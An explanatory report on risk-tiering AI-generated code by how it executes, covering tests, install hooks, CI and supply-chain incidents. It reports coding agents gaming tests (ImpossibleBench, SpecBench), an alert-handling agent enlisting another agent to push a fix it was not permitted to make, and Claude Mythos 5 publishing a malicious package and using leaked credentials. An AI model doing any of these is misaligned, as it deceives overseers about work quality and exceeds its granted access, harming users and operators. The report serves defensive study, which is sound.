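# Risk tiers for accepting AI-generated code by where and how it executes

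## How AI-written code comes to run, and with whose rights

In software development, a risk tier is a class of changes that must all pass the same checks before a team accepts them. A correction to a help page might need only an automatic check, while a change to the code that charges customers' cards might need two engineers to read every line. Teams sorted changes this way long before AI wrote code, but the sorting matters more now because so much code comes from agents, which are AI models that edit files and run commands on their own to complete a programming task.

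Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which it filed in October and amended in November. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from the same prospectus that engineers there contributed, on average, over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An AI company using its own product is a poor guide to the average firm, but nobody reads 45 times as much code as carefully as before. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, recalls in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that once most developers had several agents running at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review.

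So a team has to decide what to read closely, and one sensible basis is what each file can do when it runs. A program runs under an account and can read, change or contact whatever that account can. Those permissions are its privilege. Its reach is the set of systems and data it could damage or expose if it were wrong or malicious. Secrets, which are passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system, often extend that reach. A program that can read a secret can usually do whatever the secret allows, including on other machines.

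### One change, from workspace to live service

Suppose an online shop wants its account pages to show the date of a customer's last order, and someone gives the task to an agent. The agent might produce five kinds of file, or artifacts. The production code, which customers use, looks up the date and displays it. A migration, a script that changes the structure or contents of a live database, adds a column to hold the date. A test calls the new code and compares its answer with the right one. The build script, which turns source files into a program that can run, now also fetches a package for formatting dates. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds, tests and releases code on machines kept for that purpose, and the agent adds a few lines to the CI configuration so that the new test runs there too.

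Most real changes are narrower than this. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, sorted the files in agents' merged changes from June and July 2025, using two collections from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Between 63% and 70% of the changes touched application code and no deployment infrastructure. Another 18% to 25% touched only files such as documentation, tests and lists of package versions. About 4.5% mixed application code with infrastructure, and roughly three quarters of those edited CI files. Agents have improved a lot since mid-2025, so these shares have probably changed.

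The shop's new code first runs in the agent's workspace, usually before anyone but the agent's user has looked at it. These workspaces vary a lot. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a temporary environment for each task, where the agent can change code and run tests before formally proposing anything. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, a firewall blocks connections to unauthorized hosts by default, and GitHub destroys the environment when the session ends. The environment normally runs on GitHub's machines, but GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* explains that organizations can use machines they run themselves. Those machines may be inside the company network.

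Other agents work directly on a developer's computer. Copilot's command-line version runs commands in the user's own terminal. Its safeguards are restricting the agent to the current folder and asking permission before each action. How well the permission prompt protects users depends on how carefully they read it. Anthropic moved its developers' coding from laptops to remote virtual machines that can contact only approved destinations. Clinton notes that companies used to adopt remote machines mainly to protect intellectual property, and that these machines now also serve to contain agents.

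Next, a colleague may download the change to try it. If she builds the program and runs the tests, the agent's code runs with her permissions. It can open whatever she can, which on an engineer's laptop may include keys to the code repository and to cloud servers. The same code may now have access to much more than it did in the workspace.

The agent or its user then opens a pull request, a proposed change held for checks and approval before anyone merges it into the shared code. Opening one normally starts CI jobs, each of which executes on a machine called a runner. But by default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so its CI jobs wait until a person approves them. In March 2026, GitHub let administrators turn off this wait because it delays test results (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns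 on the settings page that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

Approving a run lets code execute on a runner, and is separate from approving its merge into the shared code. Where a project requires merge approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change, so someone else has to approve it. Many projects don't require approvals. In the 2025 data, 79% of agents' merged pull requests in one collection and 49% in the other had no comment or review from anyone but the author, a pattern Soualhi and Suleiman call silent integration. OpenAI's Codex accounted for nine tenths of the silent merges in the collection with the higher share, so the 79% reflects how people used Codex at least as much as how they treat agents in general.

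After the merge, CI runs again, this time on the shared code. These jobs often build and publish the version that customers will get, which requires secrets that a job on a proposed change doesn't need. During deployment, the migration runs against the live database under an account that can alter its tables, and the new production code starts under the service's own account and handles real customers' orders.

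### The five artifacts compared

In the table below, "approval" means approval of the merge. The entries describe common arrangements, and any given company may differ.

| Artifact | When it first runs | Under which account | What is within its reach | Whether a team can undo the effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Before approval, in the agent's workspace | The workspace's, then a developer's, then the CI job's | Any files, network connections and secrets open to that account | Removing the test is easy. A leaked secret stays leaked until someone replaces it |
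| Build script | Before approval, in the agent's workspace; again after the merge, for the release | The same accounts as a test, plus the release job's | The same as a test, plus the contents of the finished program | The team can rebuild, but cannot recall copies that customers have installed |
| CI configuration | Before approval on some triggers, otherwise after the merge | The CI job's, with rights that depend partly on the file itself | The repository, the job's secrets and sometimes the release process | Restoring the file is easy. Leaked secrets and published releases are harder |
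| Migration | After approval, at deployment (earlier on a throwaway database) | A database account that can alter tables | The live data | Sometimes. Deleted data comes back only from a backup |
| Production code | After approval, in the live service (earlier inside tests) | The service's own | Customer data and every system the service contacts | The old version can return in minutes. Payments made and data exposed remain |

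### Why review at the merge comes too late for some files

A reviewer who opens the shop's pull request on Monday might find a line in the test file that reads a secret and sends it away. Refusing the merge keeps that line out of the shared code, but the test already ran on Friday, in the workspace and again on a runner. If a secret was within reach then, refusing the merge does not get it back. The same is true of build scripts, and of CI configuration when the trigger uses the proposed version of the file rather than the one already in the shared code. For migrations and production code, refusing the merge normally does prevent the harm, because they never reach the live database or the live service.

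The two groups overlap, because production code and migrations can also run before the merge. A test works by calling production code, so the shop's new date lookup also ran on Friday, on the same runner and with the same rights as the test. Teams often try out a migration on a throwaway database before the merge too. A hostile line in either file could have done anything on the runner that a hostile test could. Only the run these files exist for, under a powerful account and on real data, has to wait for the merge.

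GitHub holds CI until a person approves the run, so one human decision comes before the code executes there. GitHub asks the approver to inspect the change first, especially any edits to the folder that holds CI configuration. This approval covers only the CI runner. By then the tests have usually already run in the agent's workspace, where the company's protections are the firewall and the absence of anything worth stealing.

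CI configuration poses a further problem because it defines the checks reviewers rely on. If a pull request edits the job that tests it, a passing result is weak evidence that the change is sound, because the edit may be the reason it passed. Soualhi and Suleiman make the stronger claim that such a result gives no independent assurance. That seems right for the edited job, but any checks the project defines elsewhere still provide some evidence.

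### Three sources of harm

Code can do damage because somebody made an ordinary mistake, because an agent misbehaved, or because an outsider got hostile code in. The damage may look identical afterward, but the causes are worth distinguishing because a check that works well against one can be nearly useless against another.

An ordinary mistake is code that does something nobody wanted, such as when the shop's migration overwrites the order dates it was supposed to copy. Agents make mistakes as people do, and they produce far more code that could contain them. But nobody has tried to hide these mistakes, so tests and careful reading have a fair chance of catching them.

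When an outsider is behind the code, it may be designed to escape notice. The outsider can submit a pull request directly, tamper with a package that somebody else's agent will install, or steer that agent by planting instructions in text it will read, a technique called prompt injection. Clinton designs Anthropic's controls against three threats, two of which are of this type: an agent that an attacker has compromised or steered into making a malicious change, and poisoned packages that the agent takes in as trusted. The third is familiar flaws in application code, now arriving in greater volume.

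The list does not include agents that go wrong without an attacker, but Clinton describes one. Anthropic has an agent that investigates alerts from its live services. It can read production logs, write new documents and post in company chat channels, but it cannot deploy a fix. After an upgrade to its underlying model, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix, though nobody had told it to do so. A human review step caught the attempt, as Anthropic had designed it to. No permission had failed, but permission to post messages in effect included whatever the agents reading them could do. Clinton concluded that the boundary has to be based on access and actions, not on the model's instructions or beliefs about what a model can do.

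The ranking of the five artifacts depends on whether the concern is mistakes or outsiders. Someone worried only about mistakes will look at damage to the live service and put tests near the bottom, since customers never run them. Tests look riskier when outsiders are the concern, because they run early, often before anyone has read them, and sometimes near secrets. A tier scheme that doesn't state which threat it addresses was probably designed with mistakes in mind.

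### What a risk tier can require

Human review is the traditional requirement, and tiers differ in how many people must approve the code and who they must be. Human review is also the scarcest resource at the volumes described above. Clinton says Claude writes about 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. The company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code and has people check a sample of the automated approvals.

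Automated review takes less human attention. The reviewer can be a conventional scanning tool or another AI model. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that an AI reviewer's verdict can count as an approval on GitHub, an option that is off by default and controlled by administrators. GitHub also cautions that Copilot's reviews may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and recommends careful human review alongside them. At Anthropic, several AI reviewers check each pull request, each with a narrow task, partly so that one can catch what another misses. According to Clinton, the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That result is useful evidence about mistakes, but it doesn't measure how well the checks catch code written to fool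 a reviewer.

Neither kind of review can stop a test that runs before the review happens. To prevent such runs, a tier can require approval first, as GitHub does by default for Copilot's CI jobs. A tier can also give the run fewer rights. Copilot cloud agent can push only to branches (separate working copies of the code) whose names begin with "copilot/", according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, and it ignores comments from people without write permission, which makes it harder for strangers to steer the agent.

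Restricting the rights of AI-written code limits the harm it can do even if nobody spots a bad line. A test that cannot access secrets cannot leak them, whether through a mistake, a misbehaving agent or an attacker. But useful work needs some rights, so teams add them back. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a product for running agents inside CI, gives the agent read-only access by default and leaves writing to separate jobs with their own limited permissions. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), this protection does not cover custom jobs or direct write permissions, so its strength depends on how a team sets up each workflow.

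## Tests

The test is among the first of the five files in the shop's pull request to execute, although it looks the least dangerous. A fair amount of code runs before the test checks anything.

### What happens when a test suite starts

A developer or a CI job normally runs all of a project's tests, called its test suite, with one command. For Python code, that command is often pytest, a testing tool. *Writing plugins*, in pytest's documentation, describes what the tool loads at startup and in what order.

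pytest begins with plugins, which are pieces of code that change how the tool behaves. Some come with pytest itself. Others come from packages on the machine: any installed package can register a plugin, and pytest loads it without asking unless someone has switched automatic loading off. Next come files named conftest.py, which hold setup code for the tests in a folder. Before pytest loads one of these, it loads any others in the folders above. Then it turns to the test files, which it has to import before it can run them, as pytest's page on importing explains.

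Importing a Python file executes it from top to bottom. Python stores functions for later use but immediately runs any instruction outside a function. So a line at the top of the shop's test file runs before any test in that file, even if the developer asked for only one test. Pytest then runs each test after any setup code that applies to it.

Pytest runs a test file, from its first line, with the permissions of the person or CI job that started pytest. Test tools for other languages load code in a different order, but they also normally run tests under the account that started them.

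A reviewer who reads only the tests can miss conftest.py, which may contain no tests. pytest treats this file as a plugin, so it can control which tests run, how they run and how pytest reports the results. A small edit to it can change the outcome for a whole folder of tests without changing the tests themselves.

### Tests as evidence for other code

Changing a test's outcome matters because teams accept code partly based on its tests. Once the shop merges its new test, every later change to the order-date code has to pass it. If somebody loosens the test to accept any date, the suite still passes today because the code is correct, but it will also pass if a later, unrelated change makes the page show another customer's date.

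A test's oracle is the part that decides whether the test passes. It is usually an assertion, a line stating what must be true. A test with no oracle runs the code and passes unless the code crashes. It still adds to coverage, the share of the code that the test suite executes, so a project can have high coverage even if its tests check very little.

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files and found that 80.2% had weak oracles or none. This figure overstates the problem because they examined only the lines each change added, so an edit to a file full of good assertions could count as having no oracle. Their weak category also includes checks that a condition is true, which are sometimes all a test needs. Among files that agents created, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to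 67% for Claude Code. Codex produced 65% of the pull requests in the data, which ends in July 2025.

Banik and colleagues had no human-written tests for comparison, but Milanese, Salzano and colleagues did in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Tests added with an agent's help lacked an oracle of their own less often (6.4%) than tests in pull requests with no sign of an agent (10.6%).

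But an assertion can check the wrong thing. Banik and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which AI-written assertions often recorded what a program does instead of what it should do, so buggy code passes. The risk is probably highest when one agent writes both the code and its test. If the shop's agent takes "last order" to include canceled orders, its test will likely expect them too, and the code will pass.

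### Agents that change the test instead of the code

An agent told to make the tests pass can do so without fixing the code. It can delete a failing test, loosen an assertion, or special-case the test by writing production code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the task.

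Code that games its tests is often hard to distinguish from an honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by taking tasks from two established sets of coding problems and altering the tests to contradict the written task. In one version, a single expected answer was wrong. In the other, the tests required two incompatible answers. They told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

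ImpossibleBench tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7; and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. One set had 349 tasks based on real bug fixes in large projects. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks when the tests required a wrong answer and 54% when they required incompatible answers. Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the incompatible version and o3 on 49%. The models averaged 33% when they had one try and 38% when they could see which tests had failed and try again. They cheated much less on short, self-contained puzzles under the same strict instructions, with GPT-5 at 2.9% on the wrong-answer version.

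On the incompatible version of the bug fixes, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and tampered with the code under test, for example by redefining "equal" so that a comparison always succeeded. A rule that sends every edited test to a human would catch most cheating that edits the tests but miss cheating that changes only the code under test.

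The same goes for making the test files read-only, which Zhong and colleagues also tried. It stopped the edits but not the special-casing. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents stop and call for a person worked well for some models. On the incompatible bug fixes, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the bug fixes. In one case a monitor missed, the agent had described the wrong behavior as backward compatibility.

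Few real tasks are impossible, so these rates don't predict how often an agent cheats on ordinary work. The models tested are also old by now. *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, against 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt discouraging hacks, the rates fell to 20% and 37.5%. Zhong and colleagues note that Anthropic had not disclosed how it built an earlier set of such problems, so the figures are hard to compare with theirs. Anthropic's figures do suggest that hacking had become less frequent but had not disappeared.

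Agents also take shortcuts on long tasks that require working software. *SpecBench* (2026) gives them 30 large programs to write, up to the core of an operating system, along with visible tests of individual features. Some agents stored the tests' expected answers in a lookup table and implemented nothing behind it. Others built features that passed their individual tests but didn't work together.

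The Java data are more reassuring, since agents in these projects do not seem to be getting code accepted by stripping out the tests. Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of the same size within the same project. Those made with an agent's help were about 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to modify an existing test and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. When they did modify a test, they removed an assertion about as often as the others, roughly 14% of the time, and almost never removed a test's last assertion. All of these pull requests had been through whatever review the project had, and people had worked on them alongside the agents, so the count misses shortcuts that somebody caught. It would also miss special-casing in production code.

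Leaving old tests unchanged is also risky, because when the purpose of some code changes, a test may keep passing without checking the new behavior. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three agents could repair failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed. Agents use failures to find what needs fixing, so they can miss an outdated test that never fails.

### The xz Utils backdoor

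Test folders can also hold material that no test uses. xz Utils is a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund announced that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran them.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that most of the hostile code was disguised inside two compressed files in the project repository's test data folder. A compression tool needs compressed samples for its tests, including damaged ones, and a reviewer who opens such a file sees only meaningless bytes. No test in version 5.6.0 used either file, so running the suite would not have revealed them.

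A build step used them instead. The project published each release as an archive for others to download and build, and the archives for these two versions contained a line that was missing from the repository. On certain Linux systems, that line made the build extract the hidden code and add it to the finished library. The repository contained the data files but no instruction to run them, so, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) pointed out, someone looking at it would have found nothing amiss. The instruction was visible in the archive, but only as one line of build code in what looked like a normal release from the project.

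The target was SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH doesn't use xz directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify SSH in a way that loads the xz library. The hostile code ran before login succeeded, and Freund thought it probably gave outsiders some form of access.

Freund came across the xz backdoor because logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A tool that checks programs for memory errors had also reported errors. Freund first suspected Debian's packaging and then traced the fault to xz itself. Version 5.6.1 of xz contained attempts to work around the memory errors, which was one reason Freund thought the person committing the changes was more likely to be involved than to have been hacked.

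By then, only a few distributions had adopted the affected versions, mostly in pre-releases. Freund reported the problem to Debian and then to a security list for distributions before going public. Red Hat gave it an official vulnerability number, and another developer, Vegard Nossum, wrote a script to detect affected machines.

Freund's account does not involve an AI agent. But some published policies give the lightest review to anything in a test folder, and they would have done so for these two files, even though a file's folder does not limit which programs can use it.

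### How closely people read tests

Even in a project with careful reviewers, a closer look at the xz test files would have been unusual. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) drew on over 300,000 reviews at Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, all large open-source projects. In reviews that contained both production and test files, 43% of the production files received a comment, compared with 29% of the test files. Yet knowing whether a file was a test was almost no help in predicting whether it would turn out to have defects.

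Tests seem to get less attention when they compete with production code for the same reviewer's time. When a change contained only tests, 48% of the files received a comment, slightly more than in changes containing only production files. The 12 developers Spadini and colleagues interviewed described missing context, difficulty moving between a test and the code it covers, and managers who allowed too little time.

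Sun, Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on six projects that use GitHub, including pandas and TensorFlow, in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026). The gap was smaller, with an odds ratio of 1.54, and about three quarters of first comments were on production files. After the projects adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, comments on tests dropped in pandas and Spark. In three other projects, the typical test file received almost no comments before or after. Sun and colleagues suspect that reviewers trust a passing check and stop reading. That is plausible, but only two projects showed a clear drop, and the six together showed a significant shift in attention only when Sun and colleagues excluded Visual Studio Code, an outlier.

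People can read a file without commenting on it, so a more direct measure for agents' work is whether any person reviewed the change at all. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. Among projects that sometimes merge without review, 69% of agents' test changes were merged with no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects decide which agent changes to review by how risky they seem.

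The 69% probably overstates current practice. Over the same period, the share of all agents' merged pull requests that nobody had reviewed fell from over half to about 12%.

Projects also accept agents' tests readily. In the data from *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 87% of agent pull requests that changed only test files (430 of 495), compared with 69% of those that changed the code under test. Reviewers may find less to object to in a test-only change. They also have more of these tests to read. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests touching a test file rose from 31% to 52% during 2025.

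### Light review with fewer rights

There is a reasonable case for reviewing tests lightly. They don't ship to users, and a team can usually delete a bad one without anyone else noticing. Spadini and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of the projects studied had bugs in their test code, but the great majority of those bugs only raised false alarms. If a team has one hour for careful review, it seems better used on the code that charges customers' cards.

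A test runs with the permissions of the job that starts it, whether or not the file ships. This is a strong reason not to ignore tests, but a weaker reason to read them more carefully before the merge, since they have usually run by then.

Running tests without secrets or write access answers the objection and keeps most of the savings. The test job gets a copy of the code but no keys, no permission to change the repository, and only the network connections it needs. A malicious test then has little to steal and nothing important to overwrite. For tests that need a database or an outside service, a team can provide a throwaway database with invented customers, or a key to a test account whose loss would do little harm.

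The restriction has to hold everywhere the tests run. If the shop tests a pull request on a bare runner but runs the same suite inside the job that publishes releases, a merged test can reach the publishing key. Testing and publishing in separate jobs prevents this. A developer who runs the suite on a laptop that holds credentials has the same problem, and can fix it by using a container or virtual machine without those credentials.

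Running a weak test on an isolated runner does not make it stronger, so the team still needs to check whether the tests are good evidence. Instead of reading everything, the team can focus on edits to old tests or a conftest.py file, which can weaken the checks on code that people already rely on. A poor new test adds little, but it leaves the existing tests in place. Running the old tests, unedited, against the new code would show whether the change passes only because somebody altered them. It would not expose code that special-cases the tests. To find that, somebody needs to read the production code or run tests that the agent has not seen.

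Isolating the test job would not have stopped the xz backdoor either, because the tests never ran the hidden code. The build did.

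## Build scripts and install hooks

Building or installing software runs a lot of code that nobody on the project wrote. For example, the date-formatting package that the shop's build script fetches may contain an install hook, which is code that runs automatically when someone installs the package.

### Why installing a package runs code

Package managers, which fetch packages and their dependencies, usually let package authors run code during installation because packages often have a good reason to do so. Some contain C code that must be compiled for the particular machine, and others download a prebuilt program to match the operating system.

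npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript. It is also the name of the public registry, owned by GitHub, from which the tool downloads. An npm package can list commands to run before, during and after its installation, and until July 2026 npm ran them without asking. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm also started a compilation on its own when it found a certain build file, even if the package listed no commands.

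Python packages are distributed either prebuilt or as source. Installing a prebuilt package mostly means copying files. If no prebuilt version exists for the machine, pip, Python's standard installer, downloads the source and builds it, which runs the package's own build code. In many older packages, that code is in a file named setup.py, an ordinary Python program that can do anything Python can.

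If a Rust package has a file named build.rs, Rust's package manager, Cargo, compiles and runs it just before compiling the package itself. A package that depends on the encryption library OpenSSL might use this script to find the copy on the machine. The script runs at the next build, not when the package is downloaded.

In all three cases, the code runs under the account of the person or CI job that ran the command. None of the three tools restricts the code's access to files or the network by default, so any limits have to come from outside the package manager, such as from a container or a firewall.

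### What a reviewer sees of a new dependency

The shop's reviewer will see a new line with the package's name and version, but not the package's code, which is in the registry. The date formatter may need three other packages, which need others, and any of them can have an install hook. According to Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026), an install before npm 12 gave every package in that dependency tree control of the machine.

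A reviewer could check the package's public repository, but the published package may differ from the code there. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) lists this gap among the blind spots that attackers exploit. In one attack on npm in 2026, Microsoft found that many malicious releases had no matching change in the project's repository. Any hook, like a test, has normally already run in the agent's workspace by the time the reviewer reads the added line.

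### Shai-Hulud

The npm worm Shai-Hulud, which GitHub learned of on September 14, 2025, spread through install hooks. Attackers took over package maintainers' accounts and released new versions of popular packages with an added script that ran after installation. The script searched each victim's machine for secrets. If it found an npm token, it could publish infected versions of the victim's packages too.

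CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) that over 500 npm packages were compromised and that the malware targeted GitHub access tokens and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. GitHub reports in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it removed the packages and blocked new uploads that showed signs of the malware.

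A second wave began in the CI system of the analytics company PostHog on November 24, 2025. This time the script ran before installation. The next day, NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reported almost 500 affected packages. The security company Wiz collected over 30,000 GitHub repositories connected to the attack. The worm had created most of them to hold stolen data, sometimes under the account of an unrelated victim, so companies had trouble finding out whether their secrets were among the data.

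Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reports that 99% of the infections came from the preinstall script, and that just two packages accounted for more than 60%. Only 23% of the infections were on developers' machines, and most of the rest were probably on CI runners, where installs run unattended. The stolen files contained up to 400,000 unique strings that looked like secrets. The malware had verified only about 2.5% of them, and over half of the verified ones were short-lived login tokens, so the total is a poor measure of the damage. But hundreds of working credentials remained, and more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid a week after the attack.

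One victim, the software company Trigger.dev, published a detailed description of the attack. An engineer ran an install command on a laptop about 16 hours after the infected packages appeared, and it finished without any warning. The company never identified the package responsible, partly because the engineer may have deleted the experimental project. The attacker used the engineer's GitHub access to copy repositories 669 times and went unnoticed for 17 hours, then overwrote 199 branches in about ten minutes. The company removed the engineer's account four minutes after noticing and restored the branches within seven hours.

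The worm could not infect Trigger.dev's own packages because the laptop held no npm publishing token, and publishing required a second login factor anyway. But the laptop's trash folder contained a private key for the company's GitHub app, which could write to customers' repositories. Trigger.dev replaced the key and found no evidence that anyone had used it. The company then turned off install scripts, started waiting three days before installing new releases, protected the main branch of every repository, and stopped using long-lived tokens to publish. In its account, the company defended the engineer, writing that "running npm install is not negligence."

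Postman, which makes API testing tools, had 17 infected packages on npm for about six hours. Chehab writes in *Root Cause Analysis* that the worm could not reach customer data because the company keeps its environments separate.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* describes further attacks in 2026, one on SAP-related packages in April and a much larger one in May, when attackers hijacked projects' release systems. On May 11 they published 84 infected versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of web development tools. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that an outside researcher noticed after 20 minutes. Microsoft describes another wave of more than 400 packages, again using a preinstall hook. This version of the malware also added files to the settings of Claude and Visual Studio Code in repositories it could write to, so a colleague's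 coding tool could start it again without installing anything.

GitHub has responded with several changes to npm, mostly to make stolen credentials less useful. After the first wave, it announced shorter-lived publishing tokens and promoted trusted publishing, which lets a specified CI job publish releases without a stored token. In May 2026 it added staged publishing. In projects that opt in, a person must approve each release with a second login factor before the public can install it. Since June, important accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), tokens that skip the second factor will no longer be able to publish directly from around January 2027.

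Trusted publishing doesn't help if malware is running inside the trusted CI job. Microsoft found code written for that case, and packages the malware publishes from the job can carry a valid record of where they came from. Staged publishing is the stronger protection because a person outside the job must approve the release, though that person still has to notice something wrong.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

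In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access but did not specify which systems were off limits. A misconfiguration had left internet access open. The model had its usual safety training but, as is normal in such tests, ran without the monitoring and blocking that Anthropic adds to released models.

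The package was online for about an hour before PyPI removed it, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. One vendor had left working credentials where a package could read them, even though it expected hostile packages. Its scanner leaked those credentials while installing the package, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database.

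Anthropic at first called the incident closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but its later assessment is harsher. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then explained away strong evidence that it was. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs of a real system, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It dropped the plan only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

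Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. That seems reasonable, because adding a date formatter to a shop's code is a very different task from the one in this test. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations when it found the problem. It has since hardened its test environments, expanded monitoring and set requirements for outside partners that run such tests.

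### Package names that models invent

An agent can also install hostile code by getting a package name wrong. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers such a name first, anyone who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026, revised in November) is the newest large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. It put 39,969 programming questions to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. In a 2024 study using the same questions, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2 is open and did about as well as the other four, so the gap between open and commercial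 models has closed at this level. All five models named nonexistent packages more often in Python than in JavaScript.

Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, partly because they counted correct code as wrong when a Python package had one name in the registry and another in the program that used it. The November revision corrected this error and checked every name against the live registries.

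Small models that people run on their own computers invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four languages and found that all of them invented packages. The smallest DeepSeek model invented 39% of the packages it named, and 49% in Rust. Larger models had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than smaller ones in the same family.

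An invented name does harm only if somebody has registered it. Churilov found 104 names that all five models produced, so one malicious package could reach users of several AI companies. But only 25 of the 2,282 invented names appeared in a registry within about six months. Churilov confirmed malware in one of them but did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Usually, an invented name just produces an error, and the agent tries something else.

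Churilov's models answered from memory, while an agent can look a name up before installing it. That should prevent many mistakes, but it fails in the dangerous case, where an attacker has registered the name and the lookup finds it. Raj and Sahu (*Names Can Hurt*, 2026) tested local models on 300 prompts and found that half of the suspicious names were already on PyPI, as poor imitations of well-known projects. A better check would also consider a package's age, author and reputation. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool by Bagmar and Saraf that inspects an agent's install commands before they run and rejects misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. It stopped 10 of 11 test attacks.

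Invented package names are probably a smaller risk than hijacked real packages. Shai-Hulud spread through genuine packages that people had good reason to use, and an agent that got every name right would still have installed them.

### Turning install scripts off

The most direct defense is not to run the hooks. pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025, and npm did the same with version 12 in July 2026. Deno, a JavaScript runtime that can install npm packages, also requires permission to run them, according to codewhisperer.dev's *package maturity gates*. npm 12 also blocks packages from web addresses or Git repositories unless the user allows them.

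Some packages stop working when npm blocks their install scripts, especially those that have to compile something. blog.stephane-robert.info expects npm 12 to break CI jobs that use such packages. The developer then approves individual scripts, and npm records the approvals in the project's package.json file. A new approval appears as a line in the pull request, so a team can require a person to review it. Without such a rule, an agent trying to get a build working could approve whatever npm blocked.

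Nearly all of the November infections came from a preinstall script, so the block would have stopped them. But it protects only people who have upgraded, and the project's own scripts still run. An attacker can also put the same malware in the package's ordinary code, which runs slightly later, when a test or the application first uses it. GitHub's argument for the change is that install scripts let malware spread faster.

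pip and Cargo still run build code by default. A user can tell pip to accept only prebuilt packages, but then anything available solely as source won't install. Cargo has a harder problem, because many Rust packages cannot compile without their build scripts.

### Lockfiles and waiting periods

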